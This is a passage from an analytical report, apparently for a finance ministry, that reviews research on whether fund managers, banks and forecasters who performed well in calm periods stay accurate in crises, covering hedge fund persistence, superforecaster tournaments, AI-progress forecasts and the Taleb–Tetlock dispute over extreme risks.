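If a market-wide trend can make an unskilled fund look good, an investor might learn more from months when the trend was unfavourable. Sun, Wang and Zheng (2018), in *Only Winners in Tough Times Repeat*, tested this with hedge funds, which are private funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. They scored each fund separately on its returns in months when hedge funds as a whole did poorly and in months when they did well. They then sorted the funds into fifths by each score and compared the groups' risk-adjusted performance over the following year.

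When funds were ranked by their results in weak months, the best fifth later beat the worst fifth by about 7 per cent. Ranking them by their results in strong months did not predict later performance. The weak-month ranking was useful for up to three years and identified both future winners and future losers.

The record is split because one kind of month may be better evidence of skill than the other. When most funds are making money, a manager can do well by joining a popular bet, and a reckless manager who puts more into it may finish ahead of a careful one. When the popular bets lose money, differences in managers' results are more likely to come from their own judgement.

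If this is right, a longer record can be worse than a shorter one. In the extreme case where skill makes no difference in strong months, a fund's average over 30 weak months and 30 strong ones would be only as reliable as an average over 15 weak months, because the strong months add luck but no skill. An investor could judge the fund better from the 30 weak months alone.

But a weak month is far from a crisis. According to *Hedge Fund Performance Persistence under different Business Cycles and Stock Market Regimes* (Stafylas, Andrikopoulos and Tolikas), Sun and colleagues counted a month as weak if hedge funds returned less than their historical median, which includes about half of all months. They also predicted performance over the next year, whatever that year was like. Their result is a good reason for the ministry to examine how its candidates did in difficult quarters, but it doesn't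 show how well either score would predict performance in a panic.

Stafylas and colleagues looked at harsher conditions and got a result that seems to point the other way. They studied 6,373 US hedge funds from January 1990 to March 2014, using the National Bureau of Economic Research's official dates for three recessions. They also used a statistical model to divide the stock market's history into a rising regime, with an average return of about 1.6 per cent a month, and a falling one, with an average of about −8.7 per cent a month. Good performance persisted for up to a year in growing economies and rising markets, mainly because the best funds kept doing well. Persistence was much weaker in recessions and falling markets.

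The two studies may both be right. Sun and colleagues asked whether a record from weak months predicts the following year, while Stafylas and colleagues asked whether the funds that are ahead during a bad period stay ahead while it lasts. A fund manager could have a skill that shows up over many weak months and still move up and down the ranking at random from one month of a crash to the next.

Weak persistence in a crash is also hard to distinguish from a lack of data. *Hedge Fund Performance Persistence and Mixed Trading Strategies* (Stafylas, Anderson and Uddin), an earlier study with a similar design, found persistence for up to a year in good times and up to six months in bad ones. It had only 34 months of recession and 36 of falling markets. Yearly intervals would have given about three observations, so the study did not test longer periods. With so few months, unreliable estimates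 alone could have made persistence look weaker.

It is also unclear whether results from bad times are more informative for other kinds of fund. Stafylas, Andrikopoulos and Tolikas cite research that found the reverse for mutual funds, which are open to the public. These funds' returns were predictable after strong stock markets but not after weak ones.

### The same managers, doing a different job

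A ranking can also change because a crisis rewards a different skill. Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2014) examined two skills of stock fund managers in *Time-Varying Fund Manager Skill*. Stock picking means owning more of the companies that will do better than the market's movements would suggest. Market timing means having more money exposed to the market before it rises and less before it falls.

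They measured market timing and stock picking from the funds' holdings. For each share, they took the difference between its weight in the fund and its weight in the whole market, then multiplied it by part of the share's later return. They used the part due to the market's movement to measure timing and the rest to measure picking.

Suppose a fund holds 4 per cent of its money in a company that makes up 2 per cent of the market, and the company's shares usually move one and a half times as far as the market does. If the market falls by 10 per cent, we would expect the shares to fall by 15 per cent, but suppose they fall by only 12 per cent. The extra 2 per cent holding then costs the fund 0.30 percentage points on timing (0.02 × 15), because the market fell, and earns it 0.06 points on picking (0.02 × 3), because the shares fell less than expected.

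The study covered 3,477 US mutual funds from 1980 to 2005. The researchers selected the 25% of funds that most often ranked high for stock picking in expansions, then looked at how those funds did in recessions.

| Selected funds compared with the others | In expansions | In recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stock picking | 0.70 points a year better | Significantly worse |
| Market timing | No better | 0.45 points a year better |

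The top left cell shows an advantage because the researchers selected the funds for it, so the recession results are more interesting. In recessions, the managers who had been best in booms were better than the rest at timing, but an investor who looked only at stock picking would have ranked them among the worst. Kacperczyk and colleagues infer that skilled managers have a general ability to analyse information, which they apply to whichever task matters more at the time. The average fund also held more cash in recessions and moved money into steadier industries such as healthcare and utilities.

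The correlation the ministry finds between calm and crisis performance will therefore depend on what it scores. A good forecaster of quarterly growth might switch to watching the banks when a panic began, and a crisis score based only on growth forecasts would miss the benefit of that switch. The finding also gives some support to the idea of a general skill that carries over from calm to crisis. The oats grown under heat did not seem to have a comparable general trait.

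However, the advantage is only 0.45 percentage points a year, much less than the ordinary differences between funds' returns, so it would be very hard to see in one manager's record. The 38 recession months came from only four recessions, and months in the same recession share many causes. The data end before the 2008 crisis. The researchers acknowledge that errors in measuring the two skills might explain part of the poor stock picking in recessions, but they argue that such errors cannot explain the better timing.

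To test whether this skill was useful for choosing funds, the researchers combined the measures of picking and timing into an index, using only information available at the time. The index gave more weight to timing as the estimated probability of a recession rose. When they ranked funds by picking or timing alone, the gap between the best and worst fifths vanished within a month. With the index, the gap lasted up to a year but was statistically significant for only about six months. Funds whose index was one standard deviation higher returned about 2 per cent more over the next year after costs. Allowing for the kinds of shares the funds held reduced that difference to about 1 per cent.

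### Banks in two crises

Few records cover two crises, so there is little evidence on whether results in one predict results in the next. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) uses such records for 347 US banks. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, investors rushed to sell risky assets, and bank shares fell. The paper compares the fall in each bank's shares from 3 August to their lowest price that year, which averaged 26 per cent, with the return on the same shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

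They considered three possibilities. Banks that did very badly in 1998 might have learned from it and done better in the next crisis. They might have kept the business model that had made them vulnerable and done badly again. Or each crisis might be unique, so the first would not help predict the second.

The results supported the second possibility. For every percentage point that a bank's shares had lost in 1998, they lost a further 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. A bank's 1998 return predicted these losses about as well as its leverage did, meaning how much it relied on borrowed money. Between July 2007 and the end of 2009, 7.5 per cent of the banks failed, and a 1998 return one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) worse predicted a probability of failure 5 percentage points higher.

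Nearly all of this effect came from the worst performers. Banks in the bottom fifth in 1998 did 23 percentage points a year worse in the later crisis than banks in the top fifth. The three groups in between did not differ significantly from the top one, so a bank that had come through 1998 very well was not clearly safer than one with a middling result. The effect also appeared only in the larger half of the banks.

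The link between banks' performance in the two crises did not depend on who was in charge. It was about the same in the 43 per cent of banks that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006 as in the rest. The banks that did badly twice tended to have more leverage, to rely more on short-term funding and to have grown faster in the years before each crisis. Investors could have seen these features in calm times.

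Banks whose shares had done well in 2006 tended to do worse in the crisis, after the researchers allowed for size, leverage and other features. This resembles a negative correlation between skill in calm markets and skill in a crisis, although one year's share performance is a crude measure of skill. Some of the risks that raised profits in the boom may also have caused the later losses.

Both crises involved forced sales and a sudden shortage of buyers for risky assets, so a bank's result in 1998 might be much less useful for predicting its losses in a crisis with different causes, just as the best oats in poor soil were not always the best in the heat. The sample also leaves out banks that disappeared between 1998 and 2006. The study measures how exposed a bank was to a crisis, not how well its managers could foresee one. An adviser's usual methods could similarly lead to the same mistakes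 again, but showing that would require evidence about advisers.

### When money follows the winners

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, raise a serious objection to using fund returns as evidence of skill. They argue that returns may fail to persist even when managers differ greatly in ability and keep that ability for years. Investors notice a good record and give the manager more money. A larger fund is harder to run well, because the best opportunities are limited and large trades move prices against the fund. Investors keep adding money until they can no longer expect to beat a passive fund after fees.

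In a simplified example with invented numbers, Nora could beat the market by 5 per cent a year with a very small fund, and Paul by 2 per cent. Every additional $100 million under management reduces each manager's advantage by 1 percentage point, and both charge a 1 per cent fee.

| | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage with a very small fund | 5% | 2% |
| Size at which new money stops arriving | $400 million | $100 million |
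| Advantage at that size, before fees | 1% | 1% |
| Advantage to investors, after fees | 0% | 0% |
| Fees earned each year | $4 million | $1 million |

Nora is by far the better manager, but from now on we should expect the two funds to have the same returns. Any ranking by those returns would be due only to luck and would not persist, while the funds' fees and sizes would still reflect the difference in skill. Berk and Green found that real funds' flows of money and survival rates were consistent with 80 per cent of managers having enough skill to cover their fees. Evidence that better managers run larger funds also fits this account.

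Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles what happens when a fund's own gains and losses move it away from its best size, and proposes a different model. But the difficulty of measuring skill by returns does not depend on the exact equations.

The argument cannot explain all of the evidence, though. It predicts that past winners and losers will have similar returns, so it doesn't explain why half of the worst large-cap funds rose to the top while the best ones fell. It also doesn't easily explain why Carhart's worst funds kept doing badly, since investors should withdraw money until returns recover, although they may be slow to do so. Sun and colleagues found persistence even among hedge funds that place few restrictions on investors, who should be able to move their money quickly.

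The objection matters most when someone applies the evidence from funds to other kinds of judgement. A forecaster's Brier score doesn't get worse because more people read the forecasts, and an AI model doesn't become less accurate on a set of questions because it gains users. There are exceptions, such as a famous economist whose prediction of a bank run may start one or persuade the central bank to prevent it. Weak persistence among funds is therefore a poor reason to expect weak persistence among forecasters or models, whose skill should be easier to see in their results.

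Reversals caused by a shared style are more relevant to economists, because they don't depend on money moving. An economist who is always gloomier than the others, like the one in the bank-failure example, has something like an investment style. The ministry can look for this by checking whether a candidate's forecasts nearly always fall on the same side of the average, and whether the candidate's best years were just the years when that side was right.

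## Whether accurate forecasters stay accurate when events change

Persistence should be easier to see in forecasting tournaments than in funds, because no inflow of money evens out the results. Much of the evidence comes from tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won and became known for identifying superforecasters.

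### How the project chose its superforecasters

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the first two years of a forecasting project. IARPA, not the researchers, selected the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree took about two hours of tests, then chose which questions to forecast. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and volunteers could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The project paid them a fixed sum for taking part, so the only reward for accuracy was a place on the leaderboard.

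The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to different conditions. Some received training in probabilistic reasoning, and some worked in teams of about fifteen who shared news and argued over the evidence. At the end of the first year, the researchers grouped the top 2 per cent of forecasters into five elite teams. They selected top performers again in later years.

Differences in skill appeared early and lasted for two years. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each, and followed both groups through the rest of the 199 questions. The gap between the groups stayed at nearly twice the standard deviation of all the forecasters' average scores. The 743 people in this analysis took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, so they were probably more committed, and perhaps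 more consistent, than the volunteers who dropped out.

### Measures of persistence

Estimates of how well accuracy persists in the Good Judgment Project range from 0.18 to 0.75, mainly because they measure different things. The 0.65 in the table comes from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, as reported in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The other figures come from Atanasov and Himmelstein.

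| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, on two random halves of the questions | 0.75 |
| Performance in one year and the next | 0.65 |
| Leaderboard ranks, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| Leaderboard ranks, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| Ranks by earnings in prediction markets, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.25 |
| Ranks by earnings in prediction markets, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.18 |

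The book also reports that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, much more than we would expect from the correlations. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65 between years, only about a quarter of the top 2 per cent will stay there the next year. For 70 per cent to stay, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. Either keeping the status was easier than earning it, or being on elite teams made the members better forecasters.

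There is good evidence that teams helped. Among the ordinary volunteers, working in a team had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, and the researchers had assigned people to teams at random. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters did not regress towards the mean for two years running. Some of them must have been lucky when the project selected them, so better working conditions probably offset the regression that would otherwise have occurred. The article describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". An employer who hires one member of such a team may therefore get that person's existing ability without the improvement that came from the working conditions.

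The title "top forecaster" does not guarantee a high rank among other strong forecasters. In the CSET Foretell forecasting tournament, another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecaster" team's, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*.

### The gap between 0.75 and 0.4

Changing conditions may not explain the drop from 0.75 to about 0.4. The random halves come from the same period and the leaderboards from successive ones, but the two figures differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that difference.

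The 0.75 figure comes from 515 forecasters who answered an average of 43 questions each over four seasons. The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21. Both halves therefore covered the same years, team and training, and someone who had plenty of free time one winter would have done better in both. Questions about the same event could also fall in different halves, so some of the same luck affected both scores. The 0.75 therefore probably overstates how closely a forecaster's later scores would match their earlier ones.

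It implies a reliability of about 0.12 for a single question, the higher of the two values in the earlier table on record length. Mellers and colleagues found an internal consistency, a measure of reliability, of 0.88 for records averaging 121 questions, which implies a lower value of roughly 0.06 for a single question.

The leaderboard figures also compare ranks, not scores. With bell-shaped scores this would hardly matter, as a correlation of 0.75 between scores would become 0.73 between ranks. But the scores in the first two years were lopsided and, as with the economists, bad forecasters stood out more than good ones. The worst forecaster was more than four standard deviations worse than the average, while the best was only two standard deviations better. A few consistently terrible forecasters can raise a correlation between scores a good deal, but they have much less effect on a correlation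 between ranks.

In the scores that forecasters saw during the tournament, anyone who skipped a question received their peers' average score on it, which pulled those who skipped many questions towards the middle. People changed teams between seasons, and some lost interest while others improved. The correlation between accuracy and a test of pattern recognition fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, so the qualities that made someone accurate changed somewhat between the start and the end.

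If a season's record of 60 questions has a reliability of 0.8, a rough correction for measurement error raises a correlation of 0.4 between seasons to 0.5 between the underlying skills, and a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.8. This range is wide, and it describes neighbouring seasons of ordinary world politics. It is therefore weak evidence of the correlation between accuracy in calm periods and accuracy in a crisis, which the finance ministry needs.

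Earnings in prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of a question, persisted least. A trader's profit depends on the size and timing of each bet and on how wrong the other traders are, so one large bet can determine whether a trader finishes the season ahead. This difference gives the ministry a reason to score its candidates' probabilities directly instead of their winnings.

Even within a single period, the correlation can be lower than 0.75. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, forecasters' accuracy on separate sets of questions correlated at 0.36 among 326 volunteers and 0.54 among 547 paid online workers. Many of the volunteers had answered few questions, so luck had more effect on their scores.

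### Longer horizons and unfamiliar subjects

Before these tournaments, Tetlock spent years scoring political experts' predictions, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts forecast up to five years ahead, and some made their forecasts in 1988. They predicted, for instance, whether apartheid would end without violence or whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. The period included one of the largest political upheavals of the century, and the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules.

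Forecasters who did better than others on easier questions also tended to do somewhat better on harder ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein list the correlations for calibration and for discrimination, which is how far a person gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

| Comparison in Tetlock (2005) | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 | 0.44 |
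| Questions inside and outside the expert's specialty | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Noise in the scores weakens these correlations, so the underlying skills must be more closely related than the figures suggest. Calibration may carry over better because it depends partly on temperament. Someone who is overconfident about next year's election is likely to be overconfident about the state of the country in five years, whatever they know about it. Experts who were in demand with the media and governments tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33), so a ministry that relies on reputation instead of track record risks choosing overconfident experts.

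Forecasters can keep the same ranking even when none of them is very accurate. Tetlock found that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts around five years ahead, and Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting* sums up Tetlock's book as showing that accurate long-term political forecasting is close to impossible. The ministry could therefore pick the best of its five candidates for a distant question and still get advice of little use.

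In the Good Judgment Project, people who did well on questions about one region or of one type tended to do well on others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the pattern. This suggests a general skill, but no question stayed open for more than 418 days.

If such a skill exists, researchers may be able to detect it without waiting for a hundred outcomes. A team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a Forecasting Proficiency Test, which combines a small number of real forecasting questions with puzzles about extending patterns, revising probabilities and handling proportions. The full test predicts more than 60 per cent of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere (a correlation of about 0.77), and the puzzles alone predict about 40 per cent (about 0.63). The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best,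 and it measures the same everyday skill as a forecasting tournament in less time.

### Forecasting AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing proven forecasters on events that depart from past patterns. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups' results.

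Overall, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But superforecasters and experts differed on AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

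| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these forecasts are treated as yes-or-no predictions, their Brier scores would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50 per cent. The superforecasters had a proven record, but on the subject that changed fastest they did worse than the experts, who were chosen for their knowledge.

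However, the four questions about AI progress provide much less evidence than four independent tests would, because they all depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved. If luck on any two had a correlation of 0.5, the four would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent questions.

The experts' lead may also come partly from a tendency to expect faster change. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts on AI and on climate were mostly different people, but in both fields they expected faster change than the superforecasters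 did. This tendency made their forecasts more accurate where technology advanced quickly and less accurate where it stalled.

Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a score in an emergency, because a rule that always predicts no change can do well in a tournament full of these questions but will miss every crisis. A cautious human forecaster can build a good record the same way.

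### What a zero correlation means

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk to trust, but they could not, because the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest.

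This correlation is between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates. It does not measure how closely short-run accuracy is related to long-run accuracy, which nobody can calculate until the long-run outcomes are known. If the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate it. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 5 per cent. Half of the poor forecasters say 1 per cent and half say 9, while half of the good forecasters say 4 and half say 6. Accuracy then has no correlation with the size of the estimate, though the good forecasters are far closer to the truth. To detect this pattern, we would check whether accurate forecasters' estimates were less scattered.

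Noise might also hide a modest relationship. Even if all 169 participants supplied both figures, chance alone could produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3, which is possible for a few dozen related questions, an observed correlation of 0.15 would be consistent with a true correlation of 0.27 between short-run skill and belief.

The result doesn't settle the debate, but it means that neither those who fear AI nor those who don't can claim the better forecasters are on their side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not bring the groups materially closer either. They also found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future,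 so short-run questions do little to separate the two groups.

More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

### Misses and hits in the pandemic

On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters estimated a 3 per cent chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases within a month. Two weeks later, they saw no reason to change their estimate, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. The reported total passed 200,000 within that month.

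A forecaster who gives a yes-or-no event a 3 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.94 if it happens, close to the worst possible score of 1. That score is evidence of poor calibration but not proof, since events with a 3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Another forecaster who had said 30 per cent gave the outcome ten times the probability, and a ministry that relies on both should shift its trust towards that person accordingly. The vote for Brexit is a much milder example. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) cites a forecast of 23 per cent just before the referendum, and events with that probability should happen almost one time in four.

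The same essay points out that others missed the pandemic too, and that the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. *A quick and crude comparison*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a survey of 18 infectious disease specialists. Their average forecast was 20,000 US cases by a date when the country had 122,653, and only three gave an 80 per cent range that contained the true figure. The specialists answered a different question from the superforecasters, so we can't tell which group was better. The ministry's choice depends on that comparison, which one group's bad miss doesn't settle.

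Good forecasters tend to revise their forecasts in small steps, and this habit may have made the February miss more likely. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.45 between the size of a person's revisions and their errors on other questions. Small steps work well when news arrives gradually. But in an epidemic where cases double every five days, the total grows 64-fold in a month, and a forecaster who adjusts a little at a time will fall behind. This explanation for the forecast of 3 per cent is only a conjecture, but the ministry could check whether its candidates have ever made a large revision quickly and been right.

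After the first shock, the superforecasters had some notable successes. In the summer of 2020 they judged it increasingly likely that a vaccine would arrive by early 2021, and the European Central Bank cited the forecast. They also accurately estimated when Disney's Magic Kingdom would reopen, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting It Righter*. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews nine questions about the return of travel, sport, entertainment and education, and calls the superforecasters "exceptionally accurate". However, Good Judgment sells their forecasts and did the scoring itself. The nine outcomes also all depended on the course of the pandemic, so they may amount to only about two independent tests.

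Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* quotes Tetlock's explanation for this mixed record. He said experts had been good at warning of the basic danger but might be less adept at adapting as the crisis developed. If he is right, a crisis requires both noticing that conditions are about to change and quickly learning how the new ones work. The first skill would be more useful to a ministry that still has months to prepare, and the second to one in the middle of a bank run. But a few striking forecasts from one pandemic, remembered because they were so wrong or so right, are not enough to estimate the correlation between track record and either skill.

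### The dispute over extreme events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for *The Black Swan*, argues that forecasting tournaments built on yes-or-no questions cannot show whether accurate forecasters stay accurate in a crisis. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" when applied to extreme risks. A forecaster can correctly predict that losses will pass some threshold without predicting how far they will pass it, which determines the damage.

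Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the point in a formula. Let *X* be the loss and *K* the threshold, and count only the losses above *K*. Then

**expected loss = *K* × P(*X* > *K*) + the sum of P(*X* > *x*) over all *x* above *K*,**

where the sum is an integral if losses can take any value. The first term is the probability from the tournament multiplied by the loss at the threshold. The second covers everything worse, and depends on how slowly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows.

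In the Pareto distribution, a common model of extreme events, the chance of exceeding *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α. A smaller α means a fatter tail, with more of the expected loss coming from the largest events. If α is above 1, the expected loss from outcomes above *K* is *K* × P(*X* > *K*) × α/(α − 1). For an event with a 5 per cent chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths, this is 50 × α/(α − 1) deaths.

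| α | Probability × threshold | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 150 |
| 1.1 | 50 | 550 |
| 1 or less | 50 | no finite value |

A forecaster who correctly says 5 per cent gets the same Brier score in every row. Taleb and colleagues estimate that the tail exponent α is below 1 for pandemics. The true expected toll is finite because the population is, but it depends almost entirely on the very worst cases. They conclude that skill at predicting the probability gives no information about the expected loss.

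In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had replied to the earlier paper that their programme aimed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, not to estimate such tails. The organisers deliberately chose events that seemed between 10 and 90 per cent likely. Tetlock and his colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. A society has to decide which alarms to act on, and better forecasters let it catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms. In the paper's illustration, a society that catches half of the real threats would also get false alarms in 16 per cent of the harmless cases with superforecasters, and in 31 per cent with ordinary forecasters.

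They add that people who advise precaution against extreme risks are also judging probabilities, even if they don't state them. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. They give the example of a president whose advisers raise their estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1 to 10 per cent. Taleb and colleagues respond by asking whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would change any practical decision.

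Taleb and Tetlock wrote a paper about this together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), and now disagree about what they meant. Tetlock and colleagues say that it recognised the approaches as complementary, while Taleb says that it denied this for fat-tailed risks. In the abstract, they warned that yes-or-no predictions capture real-world exposures poorly, which is closer to Taleb's account.

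In the formula, expected loss is proportional to the probability for a given α, so a forecaster who correctly doubles the probability also doubles the estimate of the loss. The claim that a track record gives "no information" about losses is therefore too strong. But lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 more than triples the expected loss, and a record of yes-or-no forecasts doesn't show whether the forecaster knows α. Such a record would help the ministry judge whether a bank run is coming, but would hardly help it decide how much money to set aside.

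Even when forecasters are judged only on their probabilities, it takes many questions to detect skill if the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability *q* and a rival always states three times as much. Under the Brier score, the better forecaster beats the rival by an average of 4*q*² per question, with a standard deviation of 4*q*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). The expected lead reaches two standard errors after 4(1 − *q*)/*q* independent questions.

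| True probability | Rival's forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 12 |
| 1% | 3% | about 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 4,000 |

Tetlock and colleagues accept much of this. They write that it might take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about such events, and they expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They also write that nobody has tested whether their selection and training can produce teams able to handle extreme risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

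Each side also asked for the other's results. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be as open about the performance of his strategies for hedging against extreme losses as they had been about their forecasts. Taleb and colleagues answered that a single track record can't decide a mathematical question, and asked why people who forecast so well were not richer. Their answer was right, but their question treats wealth as a track record, and wealth also depends on luck.

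Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking about smaller events that might give early warning of a disaster. The ministry could ask its five economists each month whether a particular bank's borrowing costs will pass a certain level, or whether withdrawals from money-market funds will exceed a certain sum. Such questions have middling probabilities and are settled quickly, so the economists' scores would become reliable within a year or two. The ministry would still be assuming that the economist who forecasts these smaller events best will also be the best judge of the panic itself.

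## How much credit to give for having called the last crisis

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. This may apply to an economist who predicted the last banking panic, even though the ministry might prefer that person because they seem to have already passed the real test.

### Overreacting to a noisy signal

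Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who take account of all the evidence seldom predict them. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the research, people who overreact to a signal predict extreme outcomes more often, and so correctly predict more of them.

A small model with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. In the model, economic growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to this year's departure from the average plus noise with a variance of 3. Growth accounts for only a quarter of the signal's variance, so the best forecast of the departure is a quarter of the signal. A careful forecaster predicts that amount, just as the ministry shrinks its candidates' scores, while an overreacting one predicts the full signal. A slump is a year in which growth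 is at least 1.64 points below average, which happens 5 per cent of the time.

| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.75 | 3 |
| Years in which the forecaster predicts a slump | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Share of slumps correctly predicted | under 1% | 59% |

The overreacting forecaster would do better to ignore the signal and predict average growth every year, which would give a squared error of 1. Only about one in seven of their slump predictions comes true. Yet when a slump does happen, nearly everyone who predicted it is a forecaster who overreacts.

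If the signal is 4 points below average, the careful forecaster predicts growth only 1 point below average, but raises the estimated chance of a slump from 5 to 23 per cent. A single growth figure doesn't show that increase, so the ministry has good reason to ask for probabilities.

### The Wall Street Journal's economists

Denrell and Fang tested the idea on seven Wall Street Journal surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. Every six months, the newspaper asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang defined extreme outcomes as those at least 20 per cent above or below the average forecast (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). They then compared each economist's success at predicting extremes with their overall accuracy.

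Economists who were better at predicting extremes tended to be less accurate overall. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) missed the actual figures by 41.5 per cent on average, while the others missed by 17.4 per cent.

Sung Won Sohn, a bank chief executive, ranked first in the last period after predicting high inflation when most economists expected it to fall. Sohn had visited a company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough, and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two periods before, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Sohn's average rank over the three periods was 31, slightly below the middle of the field.

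In two laboratory experiments, Denrell and Fang similarly found that people whose wild predictions succeeded were, on average, the worst predictors. Denrell thinks personality explains the wild predictions in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, people may also gamble on purpose. An economist whose sensible forecasts would rank twentieth may have a better chance of ranking first, and of making headlines, with unusual ones.

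An unsigned post on the investment site Daily Speculations reports a correlation of 0.53 between the study's measure of extreme forecasting and average error. It criticises the study for covering only three years and for using an unusual measure that could produce this result by itself. The short span is a weakness because the United States had no recession or banking panic in those years, and if the average forecast for inflation was 2 per cent, an outcome of 2.5 would count as extreme. The survey is therefore evidence about surprises in fairly ordinary times. The complaint about the measure is less convincing, because a correct forecast lowers a person's average error. If economists who called extreme outcomes more often still had larger average errors, they must have made a lot of bad forecasts too, as the theory predicts.

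### Who called the crisis?

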